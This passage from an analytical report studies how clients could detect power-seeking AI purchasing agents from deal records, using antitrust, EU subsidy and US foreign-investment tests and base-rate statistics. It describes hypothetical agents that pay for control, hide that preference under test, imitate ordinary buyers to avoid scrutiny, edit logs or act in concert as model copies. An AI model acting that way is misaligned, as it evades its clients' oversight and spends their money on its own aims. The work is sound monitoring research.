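Some deals should replace the control right with a worthless right described at the same length, such as the right to a printed copy of the annual report. If a model pays for that too, it may simply like deals with extra features.

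The researchers also need to separate preferences from mistakes. In some runs, they should ask the agent to calculate the client's income from each deal and say whether it expects control to earn anything beyond the stated amount. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to estimate both together. It varies the stakes, the length of the game and the other player's behaviour across 500 random scenarios per game, so that different preferences favour different actions.

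Researchers have already tested whether models will give up something they were told to maximise. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Keeling and colleagues told models to score as many points as possible, then said that the highest-scoring move would cause them pain of a stated intensity. By varying the intensity, they could see when a model would give up points to avoid the pain. The proposed experiment would similarly vary control.

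A human group should face the same deals and choose for another participant, who receives the income. Most people in the earlier experiments, such as the principals in Bartling, Fehr and Herz's study, decided about their own money. People who invest for someone else might pay more for control because they don't bear the cost, or less because they feel responsible for the money. Another group could choose between keeping control and giving it to an AI system. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that people often preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, even though they would have earned more by letting the AI negotiate.

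The researchers could make the test harder to recognise by repeating it inside a longer job. The agent would spend several simulated weeks buying supplies and investing spare cash, and would find the same deals among hundreds of ordinary contracts. An agent that paid for votes only on the menu might have been acting out a role, while one that paid for them only in the job might have been hiding its preference when the test was obvious.

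### Which results would count for and against

Deals in which control earns the client nothing are the most informative, because the client's earnings can't explain any control premium the agent pays by giving up income. The table shows what four kinds of agent might pay in these deals.

| Kind of agent | Agent holds control for one decision | Agent holds control in later rounds | Employee holds control in later rounds |
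|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only the client's income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has learned that good investors buy control | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Likes making decisions | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Wants control as a means to later goals | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The hypothesis that power-seeking agents regularly give up income for control predicts the outcome in the last row and a premium for all four assets, not only for the data centre and the investment fund.

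The result should also hold for clients with different goals. An agent that pays a premium for control of a timber company on behalf of a conservation charity may just be doing its job. If it pays the same premium when it works for a pension fund, the client's goal can't explain the purchase.

Several results would count against the hypothesis. The agent might give up nothing for useless control, or pay the same amount whoever holds it. The premium might also disappear when the researchers swap the order of the deals, or when they exclude choices in which the agent miscalculated the income.

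If people also gave up 6 only for lasting control they held themselves, the model might have learned to do so from human writing. Its clients would still lose money, but the result would be weaker evidence that AI agents have a special tendency to seek power. Learning from human writing would be a less convincing explanation if the model's premium were several times the human one.

If the agent paid no premium, the researchers would need to show that their method could have detected one. Buchanan and Foster trained a model towards a chosen attitude to risk and then checked that its choices matched. Researchers could do the same for control by training one copy of a model to value lasting control at 6 and checking that the estimate comes out close to 6. They could train a second copy to hide that preference whenever it suspected a test. If the long purchasing job revealed the second copy's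 preference and the menu didn't, researchers would have a reason to trust the job more than the menu.

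## How the law identifies deals that sacrifice profit for power

Courts and regulators judge real deals from prices, contracts and internal documents, because they can't offer a buyer the same deal with and without voting rights. Competition courts look for profit that a company gave up to weaken its rivals. European regulators ask whether an investor interested only in returns would have agreed to the same terms. US officials who review foreign investment start with what the buyer could decide after the deal, whatever it paid.

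### Losing money to weaken a rival

Suppose a ferry company competes with a small rival on one route. At a fare of $10, it earns $100,000 a month. At $7 it would earn $60,000, and the rival would eventually leave. At $4 it would lose $20,000 a month, and the rival would leave quickly. Passengers like low fares, so a court needs a way to tell an illegal cut from ordinary competition.

The US Department of Justice's report *Competition and Monopoly*, which the department withdrew in May 2009, describes two tests. The *profit-sacrifice test* compares the company's conduct with available alternatives that would have harmed rivals less. Both lower fares fail because the $10 fare earns more in the short run. The *no-economic-sense test* has several versions. Under one, conduct passes if it earned anything apart from the benefit of excluding rivals. The $7 fare passes because it brings in $60,000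 a month even while the rival is running, but the $4 fare fails.

American courts demand more than this in cases of *predatory pricing*, or selling at a loss to drive out or discipline a competitor. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). The cigarette maker Liggett introduced cheap generic cigarettes in 1980. Brown & Williamson, which was losing customers to them, launched its own in 1984 and offered wholesalers bigger discounts. Liggett argued that Brown & Williamson was selling at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices, so that fewer smokers would abandon the expensive brands. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the trial court tripled, but the judge then overturned the verdict.

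The Supreme Court agreed with the judge. It accepted that a reasonable jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for 18 months and had meant to harm competition. But Liggett also had to show a reasonable prospect of *recoupment*, meaning that Brown & Williamson could later earn back its losses through higher prices. Brown & Williamson had 11 to 12 percent of the market, so it would have shared the gains from any price rise with five other companies. To break even, it would have needed the industry to make about $9 in extra profit for every $1 it lost.

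For the ferry company, charging $4 instead of $10 costs $120,000 a month, which is the loss plus the profit it could have made. Over five months, that comes to $600,000. If the company can then earn $150,000 a month without the rival, which is $50,000 more than before, it needs a year to recover the money, or slightly longer with interest. If anyone with a boat can enter the route within six months, the company won't recover it. To prove recoupment, a plaintiff therefore needs evidence about the company's costs and prices and about the whole market, including how easily new competitors could enter.

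The Court applied the same standard to buyers in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007), a case closer to the choice between deals A and B. A sawmill that had gone out of business accused Weyerhaeuser, which bought about 65 percent of the region's alder logs, of overpaying for logs to ruin its competitors. The trial judge told the jury it could find against Weyerhaeuser if the company had paid more than necessary in order to keep logs from the other mill. The Supreme Court rejected this test as too loose, because a mill may bid high after misjudging how many logs it needs, to supply more customers, or to stock up in case logs become scarce. An agent that buys control early because it might not find a seller later is hedging in the same way as a mill that stocks up.

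Critics of the profit-sacrifice test make a similar point about investment in general. If the ferry company spends $500,000 on a faster boat, it gives up profit this year and may well take the rival's customers next year. The Department of Justice report notes that almost every substantial investment, such as a new factory, gives up profit now for gains later. It adds that plaintiffs can always think afterwards of a more profitable course that the company may never have considered. The test can also miss harmful conduct, because deceiving customers about a rival's product may cost almost nothing. The report rejects the profit-sacrifice test and says the no-economic-sense test should not be the only standard.

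Einer Elhauge, a Harvard law professor, objects in *Monopolization Standards* that a test based on sacrificed profit only restates the original problem. To say that the ferry company gave up $40,000 by charging $7, a court has to treat the $10 fare as the proper comparison, and that choice already involves a judgment about how a company in its position should compete.

### Would a private investor have done it?

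European Union law restricts government subsidies to companies, but a government may invest in a company on the same terms as anyone else. To tell an investment from a subsidy, the European Commission uses the *private-investor test*, asking whether a private investor in a similar position would have made the same deal. Suppose a regional government puts €10 million into a shipyard and expects a return of 3 percent a year. If private investors would want 9 percent for the same risk, the investment fails the test. The region can't defend it by pointing to the jobs it saved, because a private shareholder would get nothing from those. It can point to profits that it expects in ten years, because private investors sometimes wait that long too.

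This test handles honest investment better than the profit-sacrifice test does, because it compares the whole expected return with what the market would require. But it depends heavily on forecasts. In 1997 France gave its state-owned electricity company, EDF, a tax concession, and it later argued that it had acted as a shareholder adding capital to its own company. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that a tax concession could in principle count as a shareholder's investment. But a government that relies on this argument needs objective evidence that it made the decision as a shareholder, such as an estimate of the return made before or at the time of the deal. A study produced later isn't enough. The Commission then re-examined the case and in 2015 ordered EDF to repay €1.37 billion.

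The timing rule doesn't stop an official who wants the deal from writing an optimistic forecast in advance. There may also be no good private comparison, since few private investors have ever owned a national electricity system. And private investors make bad deals too, so an unusually low return may reflect poor judgment rather than a political aim.

A newer law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, deals with money from governments outside the EU. It has applied since July 2023 and covers takeovers and public contracts. The Commission asks whether a company received support it couldn't have obtained on normal market terms, and whether that support distorts competition within the EU. Cheap finance can raise a bid considerably even if the buyer places no value on control. A business that earns 8 a year forever is worth 100 to a buyer who pays 8 percent for its money and 133 to one who pays 6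 percent, so the second buyer can bid a third more.

The takeover of the German chemicals company Covestro by ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, raised this concern. *Creative FSR Remedies to Counterbalance Ex-EU Subsidies and Support Sustainability Objectives*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the European Commission feared that state backing had let ADNOC bid on terms its rivals couldn't match. Macfarlanes' *European Commission conditionally approves ADNOC/Covestro deal* reports that the Commission's in-depth investigation confirmed the concerns and identified two subsidies in particular: an unlimited state guarantee for ADNOC and a capital increase that ADNOC had promised Covestro. The Commission approved the takeover in November 2025 after the companies agreed to conditions.

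The Commission reached a similar result a year later when the Chinese retailer JD.com bought CECONOMY, which owns the MediaMarkt and Saturn electronics shops. The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026) describes the main conditions. For ten years, any financing or other dealings between the two companies must be on market terms, and JD.com must offer its warehousing and technology to other retailers on the same terms as CECONOMY. An independent trustee will check that these conditions are met. The Commission did not have to establish why JD.com wanted the shops.

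It's hard to tell how many distorted deals this system misses. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Proposes Targeted Simplification to the Foreign Subsidies Regulation Framework* (2026) counts 272 merger notifications up to the end of May 2026, three of which led to an in-depth investigation. The Commission had not used its power to call in a deal below the size thresholds. If the other 269 notified deals were harmless, almost all the paperwork fell on buyers whose deals posed no problem. The Commission's July 2026 review found the system "fit for purpose" but acknowledged concerns about its cost, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU's First FSR Review* (2026). The Commission plans to raise the merger notification thresholds and hopes to adopt the changes in 2027.

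### Rules that look at control

A committee of US government agencies, led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review a deal that gives a foreign buyer control of an American business even if the buyer paid an ordinary price. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control*, as it stood in the government's online edition (eCFR) in August 2026, defines control as the power, "whether or not exercised," to decide important matters, such as closing a plant, ending a significant contract, dismissing senior managers and setting the rules for confidential technical information. The power can come from shares, board seats, a contract or an informal arrangement.

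The regulation includes examples, and the size of the stake turns out to be a poor guide to the answer.

| What the investor gets | Control? |
|---|---|
| 7% of the votes and the right to end significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% of the shares and vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% of the shares, one of seven board seats and standard protections for small shareholders | No |
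| 20% of the shares, two protective vetoes and a binding promise to stay passive | No |
| 2% of a partnership and sole authority over its important decisions | Yes |

The standard protections include a veto over selling all of a company's assets. They let an investor defend its money without running the business, so they don't count as control by themselves. Officials read contracts, board rules and side agreements to compare the investor's rights with the list of important decisions. They also need to know whether investors are working together. In another of the examples, five foreign investors each hold a tenth of the votes in a company. They control it if they have an informal arrangement to act together, but not if they have none.

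Control makes a deal subject to the review, but the decision depends on the security risk. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese executives, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy training site in Oregon. The government did not have to show that Ralls had overpaid. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Classified evidence can stay secret, so outsiders have no good way to tell how often these decisions are wrong.

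Control is a very crude sign of motive because it covers buyers who want profit as well as those who want influence. It can also miss influence that falls just short of the definition. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) implemented a 2018 law that extended the review to some investments that bring no control. Parts of the regulations use a simple voting threshold instead. The eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, for example, sets the threshold at 25 percent for a foreign buyer's stake in an American business. A threshold is easier to apply than a list of powers, but a buyer can avoid it by stopping at 24 percent.

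Disclosure rules for listed companies have the same weakness. In the United States, an investor that acquires more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares must generally report it. On the full form, the investor must state where the money came from and what it plans to do with the company. Investors who don't seek to influence control can file a shorter form. The reporting requirement depends on the size of the stake, and regulators rely largely on the investor's own statement for evidence of motive. A hostile bidder may describe its plans vaguely, and an index fund with no interest in influence may pass 5 percent by tracking the market.

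### Applying the tests to an AI agent

No court or regulator appears to have used any of these methods to decide whether an AI agent was seeking power. The earlier cloud contract illustrates how they would work. In it, a purchasing agent paid $112,000 for computing capacity with administrator rights when the same capacity cost $100,000 without them. Suppose the capacity is worth $150,000 to the company.

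| Method | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Profit sacrifice | This contract with the cheaper one | Suspicious unless the rights save at least $12,000 |
| No economic sense, in the weaker version | The contract's value without the rights and its price | Acceptable, since the company still gains $38,000 |
| Recoupment | The $12,000 and what the company could earn back through market power | Acceptable, since the contract brings no market power |
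| Private investor | The agent's choice and that of a buyer who cares only about the company's profit | Depends on what the agent could reasonably expect the rights to save |
| Control | The agent's new powers and a list of important ones | Needs review at any price |

The recoupment requirement would be a particularly bad model for detecting power-seeking. Evidence that a firm expected to earn its money back helps to prove predatory pricing, and Brown & Williamson escaped liability because it had no realistic way to recover its losses. But an AI agent that kept paying for control with no prospect of recovering the money would be more worrying than one that expected a profit, because an expected profit helps to explain the purchase innocently and reduces the unexplained control premium.

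The private-investor test fits best because it covers almost exactly what the unexplained control premium is meant to measure. The imaginary investor would be a buyer with the agent's information, the client's goals and no interest in control for other purposes. A client could also apply the rule from the EDF case by requiring the agent to record, before signing, what it expects control to earn, and by ignoring explanations it produces later. Since the agent may exaggerate, a person or a different AI system should make a separate forecast from the same information.

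But a test based on money can't detect control that costs nothing. If the supplier had included administrator rights for free, there would be no premium to explain. A list of powers, like the one in the foreign-investment rules, would cover such a deal. For an AI agent, the list might include the power to grant access, change or delete logs, approve its own spending, and block its own replacement. A client could review every contract that gives the agent one of these powers and use the private-investor test to decide which contracts need an explanation.

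The client could also tolerate more false alarms than a court can. The Supreme Court set a high bar partly because a mistaken verdict might discourage other companies from cutting prices, and Liggett's tripled award would have been $148.8 million. The client would only be asking an employee to spend ten minutes on a cloud contract, although thousands of these requests would eventually lead people to approve contracts without reading them.

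### What existing filings would miss

Most of an AI agent's purchases would never appear in filings under these laws. Companies generally have to report a merger under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation only if one of them, such as the target of a takeover, has at least €500 million in EU turnover and the companies have received more than €50 million from foreign governments over three years. Planned changes would raise these thresholds. US foreign-investment review doesn't cover purchases by one American company from another, and the disclosure rules apply only to shares in listed companies. For example, a $112,000 cloud contract between two American firms falls outside all three.

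Small holdings can also add up without triggering a report. Suppose 30 clients each use their own copy of the same AI model to invest, and each copy buys 2 percent of the votes in the same company. Together the clients hold 60 percent, though each is below the 5 percent reporting threshold. US disclosure rules treat investors who agree to act together as one group, but these clients may not know of each other. Their agents could vote the same way because they are copies, without any agreement for a regulator to find.

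Even a complete filing would normally name the client, who is the legal owner, and not the agent that decides how to vote. There is usually no public filing for access permissions. The company's logs would show that only the agent can read the administrator password, but an agent with administrator rights may be able to edit those logs.

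## Whether deal records could give warning of power-seeking

A client can know far more about its agent's deals than any regulator does, because it can keep records of the prices, the offers the agent turned down and its own instructions to the agent. These records could give the client good reason to look more closely at an agent, but they couldn't prove that the agent seeks power. Nobody appears to have searched the deals of real AI agents for power-seeking in this way, so the numbers below for such agents are assumptions.

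The signal to look for is an unexplained control premium that recurs across unrelated assets.

### Estimating the premium

For each purchase, the client compares a similar deal without control to find the premium, then subtracts what an independent forecast expected control to earn. It then checks whether the remainder keeps the same sign from one asset to the next. Suppose an agent made these six purchases:

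| Asset | Income given up for control | Expected money from control | Unexplained premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Shipping line | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Data centre | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Newspaper | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Timber company | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Hotel chain | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The average unexplained premium is 4, and five of the six are positive. This is weak evidence that the agent has a preference for control. If it had none and the forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, at least five of six premiums would be positive 11 percent of the time. With 20 deals, at least 17 would be positive only about 0.1 percent of the time. But more deals help only against random errors. If the forecaster always forgets that control lets the client cancel wasteful contracts, the unexplained premiums will tend to be positive however many deals the client studies.

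The hardest part is finding a similar deal that doesn't include control. For listed companies, the client could use the share price just after a sale is announced, as Dyck and Zingales did, because it already reflects how investors expect the new owner to affect earnings. The client would still have to subtract any money that only the new owner will get.

Subtracting the later price can also understate the value of control. A buyer who will make the shares more valuable won't pay for all of the improvement if they bargain well. Dyck and Zingales estimated that sellers captured about two thirds of the gains from a sale. Correcting for this raised their estimate of the value of control in the United States from 1.8 to 3.5 percent of a company's equity.

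The premium also depended on the kind of deal. It was 9.6 percentage points higher when the buyer got more than half the votes and 5.5 points lower when the company had recently failed to make a profit. Foreign buyers paid about 6 points more, perhaps because sales open to them attract more bidders. An agent that mostly buys majority stakes in profitable foreign companies could therefore seem to overpay if the client compared it with the average buyer. Albuquerque and Schroth (2009) add in *The Determinants of the Block Premium and of Private Benefits of Control* that whether a block sells above or below the market price depends on how well its holder could fight a takeover bid.

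A cloud contract has no share price, but a client could run an experiment instead. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025) built a mock online shop and had three models choose among eight products on a page. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels, then estimated how much weight each model gave each feature. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row had a weight of 1.224 and the logarithm of the price had a weight of −1.623. A seller who moved up from the bottom row could therefore multiply the price by *e*^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, without making the model less likely to choose the product.

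A client could add control rights to a random selection of the offers its agent sees, then convert the weight the agent gives them into a price in the same way. The agent might give weight to control only when the deals offer similar incomes. In a similar case, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which covers more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, reports that models became much more sensitive to price when the products had equal ratings.

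### The records a client would need

If the client keeps records of only completed purchases, honest mistakes can look like a preference for control. Suppose an agent receives 40 offers in which control costs 20 and will earn 15. It overestimates the earnings by 10 half the time and underestimates them by 10 the other half, so it buys when its estimate is 25 and refuses when its estimate is 5. Each of the 20 purchases has an unexplained premium of 5, although the agent's errors average zero across all 40 offers. An agent that forecast the earnings correctly but valued control for its own sake at 6 would have bought all 40 at the same premium. The client can tell the two agents apart only if it has also kept records of the rejected offers.

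The client also needs a description of the control rights in each offer, including who would hold them, and the forecast made before the agent signed. It needs the agent's full instructions, including any from the developer, and the version of the model that made each deal. Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the model's preference from the bottom row to the top row, so deals from before and after such an update may differ as much as deals from two different buyers.

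Liang and Xu had leading models from different companies negotiate with each other, then swapped which one was selling. The swap changed the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points. An agent might therefore pay more for control in one deal than in another just because the seller used a different model.

Some existing systems could supply part of this record. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents interviewed people about what they wanted, then posted items, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel. A market like this can preserve unsuccessful offers as well as completed sales. AP2, a protocol for payments by AI agents, creates an audit trail for every transaction. According to PayPal, its "mandates" are signed records of what the user intended, which could help show whether a client authorised a purchase. But a payment trail doesn't list the offers an agent refused,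 so the client would have to record those itself.

### How much one flag means, and how much three mean

Suppose a client's test flags any deal with a large unexplained premium. Assume that 1 agent in 1,000 seeks power, and that the test flags 80 percent of deals by these agents and 5 percent of deals by others. These rates don't come from the published tests of AI systems, which measured different behaviour. Among 100,000 agents, 100 would seek power and 99,900 would not. If each agent made one deal, the test would flag 80 of the power-seeking agents and 4,995 of the others. The chance that a flagged agent seeks power is therefore 80 in 5,075, or 1.6 percent.

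If each agent makes two or three deals and the flags are independent, the chance rises quickly for agents flagged every time. The last column adds the assumptions that 1 percent of the other agents habitually prize control and that the test flags 80 percent of their deals too.

| Flags in a row | Power-seeking agents | Other agents | Chance that a flagged agent seeks power | Chance if 1% of the others habitually prize control |
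|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Two | 64 | 250 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Three | 51 | 12 | 80% | 8.9% |

If a small group of agents has a harmless habit that the test can't distinguish from power-seeking, the chance that an agent flagged three times is power-seeking falls from 80 percent to about 9. More flags would barely raise it, because with 999 habitual agents and 100 power-seeking ones, the chance can't exceed 9.1 percent.

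The flags might also not be independent because the same forecaster could make the same mistake about all three assets, in which case three flags are little more evidence than one. Copies of a single model probably share any habit or goal that the model picked up in training, so flags on thirty copies are closer to evidence about one agent than about thirty.

The meaning of a flag count also depends on the number of deals. Over 100 deals, an ordinary agent would get about five flags by chance and a power-seeking one about 80, so three flags would be strong evidence that an agent is ordinary.

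Requiring three flags in three deals misses 49 of the 100 power-seeking agents. If the client looked at five deals and acted on three or more flags, it would catch 94 of the 100. But it would also flag 116 other agents, even if there were no habitual agents, and the chance that a flagged agent seeks power would fall to 45 percent.

Computer security has the same problem with rare events. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagines a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from break-ins. If a detector recognises all 20 but also raises false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, only about two thirds of its alarms will be real. If it recognises 70 percent of the break-in entries at the same false alarm rate, that share falls only to 58 percent, so the share depends far more on false alarms than on missed entries. Axelsson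 expects staff to stop paying attention to the alarms once most of them are false.

The same is true of the client's test. If the test flagged every deal by a power-seeking agent, the chance that an agent is power-seeking after one flag would rise only from 1.6 to 2.0 percent. If it instead cut false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent, that chance would rise to 7.4 percent.

All of this depends on the assumption that 1 agent in 1,000 seeks power, and nobody knows the true figure. If it were 1 in 10, an agent flagged once would have a 64 percent chance of being a power-seeker.

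### Managers and bidders who overpay

Human managers have produced a record much like the one the test is meant to detect. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that managers have reason to make their firms too large, because growth gives them more resources to control and tends to raise their pay. The temptation is greatest when a firm has *free cash flow*, the cash left after it has funded every worthwhile project.

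Oil companies had plenty of spare cash after the price of crude rose tenfold during the 1970s. They kept spending heavily on exploration even though the average return was below the cost of capital. They also bought companies in other industries. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, Exxon bought an electrical manufacturer and an office equipment maker, and several others bought mining companies. Jensen ranks these purchases among the least successful of the decade, and blames both bad luck and a lack of expertise outside oil. The bad luck included the collapse of the minerals industry, which could hurt several purchases at once, so an observer shouldn't treat their losses as independent evidence.

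An AI agent might behave like these managers if its developer rewarded it for the amount of money it managed. Jensen saw debt as a remedy, because interest payments force managers to give up cash they might otherwise waste. A client could similarly require its agent to return spare cash every month. This would limit the agent's purchases whatever its motive, but the client wouldn't learn from it why the agent was making them.

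Other managers overpay because they think too highly of themselves. *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* (Roll, 1986) proposed this as an explanation for takeovers, and *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) tested it on large American companies between 1980 and 1994. To measure overconfidence independently of the takeovers, Malmendier and Tate looked at chief executives' own stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's wealth already depends heavily on the company, so a cautious one uses the options well before they expire. Malmendier and Tate classed those who held on until the last year as overconfident.

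The overconfident chief executives made more acquisitions, especially outside their company's line of business, and investors reacted more negatively to their bids. Malmendier and Tate point out that overconfident managers, unlike those who want an empire, believe they are serving their shareholders. Both kinds would buy a lot of companies, so the purchases alone couldn't show which motive a manager had.

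An AI agent has no stock options, but its client can compare its forecasts with what happened later. If the forecasts were consistently too high, the client could show the agent its past errors and see whether it bids less, as a merely overconfident agent should. If the agent accepts lower forecasts but still pays as much for control, overconfidence becomes a poor explanation.

### Good reasons and ordinary mistakes

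Control is sometimes worth more to one buyer than to others. Suppose a company is worth 100 on its own. One bidder could save 30 by combining it with a business it already owns, and a rival could save 10. In the kind of auction that Malmendier and Tate model, the rival drops out at 110 and the first bidder wins at that price. The winner has paid 10 more than the company is worth on its own and still gains 20. An observer who assumed typical savings of 5 would report an unexplained premium of 5. A client that owns many businesses could have savings like these in one industry after another, and the observer would then repeatedly flag its agent for good deals.

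The client's own instructions may also explain the premium. Liang and Xu told their agents how patient to be. Some of the variation in how the agents split the gains came from factors built into the experiment, and these instructions accounted for 90 percent of that part. An agent told to close deals quickly might therefore overpay for everything, including control. The client should compare the agent's control purchases with its other purchases under the same instructions before concluding that the agent places special value on control.

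Plain mistakes can recur too. In an auction for a company worth the same to everyone, the winner is likely to be the bidder who overestimated it most. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) explains that a bidder who doesn't lower its bid to allow for this will overpay on average, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. AI bidders had the same problem in the simulated auctions of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), where the average winner lost 2.54 when there were four bidders and 5.55 when there were seven.

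Overpaying because of the winner's curse could easily look like a preference for control. If several bidders compete for a controlling stake, while the agent can buy an ordinary bond at a listed price, the agent would overpay mainly when it buys control. To tell the two explanations apart, the client could check whether the agent also overpays in auctions for assets that carry no control.

The clearest example of an agent repeatedly paying a premium without any interest in power is the preference for the top row of a list. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would pay roughly double the price for a product in that row, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would pay about 17 percent more. These estimates combined eight kinds of product, including toothpaste and washing machines. If an online marketplace listed deals with votes first, such an agent would seem willing to pay for votes. Telling the models to ignore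 position made little difference, but a client could solve the problem by shuffling the list. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may have different quirks.

### When an agent expects scrutiny

A power-seeking agent may also avoid leaving a suspicious record. Signalling theory explains when behaviour reveals something hidden. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the classic model, which Michael Spence published in 1973. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but education is more costly for the less able ones. If the higher wage for educated workers makes education worthwhile only for able applicants, only they will get it, and employers can then infer ability from education even if it teaches nothing useful.

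Buying like an ordinary investor is weak evidence that an agent is harmless, because a power-seeking agent may give up little by doing the same. Suppose control of a company is worth 6 more to such an agent than the price, but being detected would lose it later opportunities worth 100. If it thinks the purchase has a 10 percent chance of exposing it, the expected loss is 10, so it refuses the deal as an ordinary buyer would. At 5 percent, the expected loss is 5, so it buys. Checking deal records would therefore tend to catch agents that don't expect anyone to notice and miss the more careful ones.

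Imitation weakens the evidence from a clean record much more than it weakens the evidence from flags. Under the earlier assumptions, and with no habitual agents, three deals without a flag would reduce the chance that an agent is power-seeking from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 107,000. If half of the power-seeking agents imitated ordinary buyers perfectly, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 2,000.

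The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests by a panel of scientists, similarly warned that people who pose serious security threats, such as spies, have the strongest incentive to learn how to defeat the test. It also concluded that an inaccurate test may still deter people who believe it works. Likewise, an agent that buys like an ordinary investor because it expects a review has still bought less control than it otherwise would have, although it may be waiting for a more valuable opportunity.

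Deal records would show no premium for control that agents got free or cheaply, and agents can also trade something other than money for control. In the simulations in *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents made loans, promised each other access to scarce work and traded votes for access. A record of cash prices would miss the trades in votes. It would also miss power gained without a deal, such as the hoarded resources and unneeded data that *SysAdmin* counts as signs of power-seeking.

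### Does the agent ask for permission?

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest using an AI system's willingness to seek human input as a signal, which may be harder to imitate. When a person replaces the system's choice with their own, the system loses more the further its goals are from that person's. A misaligned system should therefore lose more by asking for input.

For example, suppose a client rejects any control purchase that won't pay for itself, and gives a larger budget to agents that ask before buying control. When the client says no, an agent that cares only about the client's income loses nothing, but a power-seeking agent loses a purchase worth 6 to it. If the larger budget is worth 4 to either agent, only the first agent will ask. If the budget is worth 10 to the power-seeking agent, it will ask too, so too generous a reward for asking could leave the client unable to tell the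 two agents apart.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that counting requests probably isn't enough, since a system could ask only about matters on which it already agrees with people. An agent that requested approval for 49 orders of office supplies but bought administrator rights without asking would have asked about 98 percent of its purchases. They suggest also considering what the requests are about. The client could, for instance, decide in advance which powers require approval and check a random sample of the other deals.

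### What a client could reasonably do with a flag

A flag is a good reason to review a deal. The National Research Council gives the example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who take a lie detector test. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. A version set to fail fewer people would fail only 39 loyal employees but miss 8 of the spies. The Council recommended that agencies using lie detectors for such screening treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee.

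A client also has to decide how quickly to respond. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this problem in computer security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. A client could check an AI agent's instructions and the forecast after one flag, and save a longer investigation for agents that keep getting flagged.

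The Council found no accurate follow-up test for people who fail a lie detector test. A client may be in a better position, because it can offer its agent new deals and change who would hold the control. Suppose a second test of this kind flags 80 percent of power-seeking agents but only 5 percent of all others, including the habitual ones. For agents that already had three flags, a fourth from this test would raise the chance of power-seeking from 9 percent to 61 percent, while another flag from the original test would raise it only to 9.1 percent. This improvement depends on the second test separating the two groups as well as the example assumes, and a careful agent might recognise the test.

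Whether the client should do more than investigate depends on the cost. Suppose a power-seeking agent would eventually cost the client 10,000. After one flag, the 1.6 percent chance that the agent is power-seeking gives an expected loss of about 160. That risk alone justifies spending 50 to require approval for the agent's next control purchases, but not 2,000 to replace the agent. After three flags, replacement would be worthwhile if the chance were 80 percent but not if it were 9 percent, and the client can't tell from the deal records which figure is right.

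The client may still have reason to replace an agent that keeps overpaying, because it is losing the client's money whatever its motive. But the client shouldn't tell other users or a regulator that the records prove the agent seeks power. A developer also shouldn't use a clean record to certify that an agent is safe, since a power-seeking agent could keep its record clean by carefully imitating an ordinary agent or by gaining control without giving up any cash flow.
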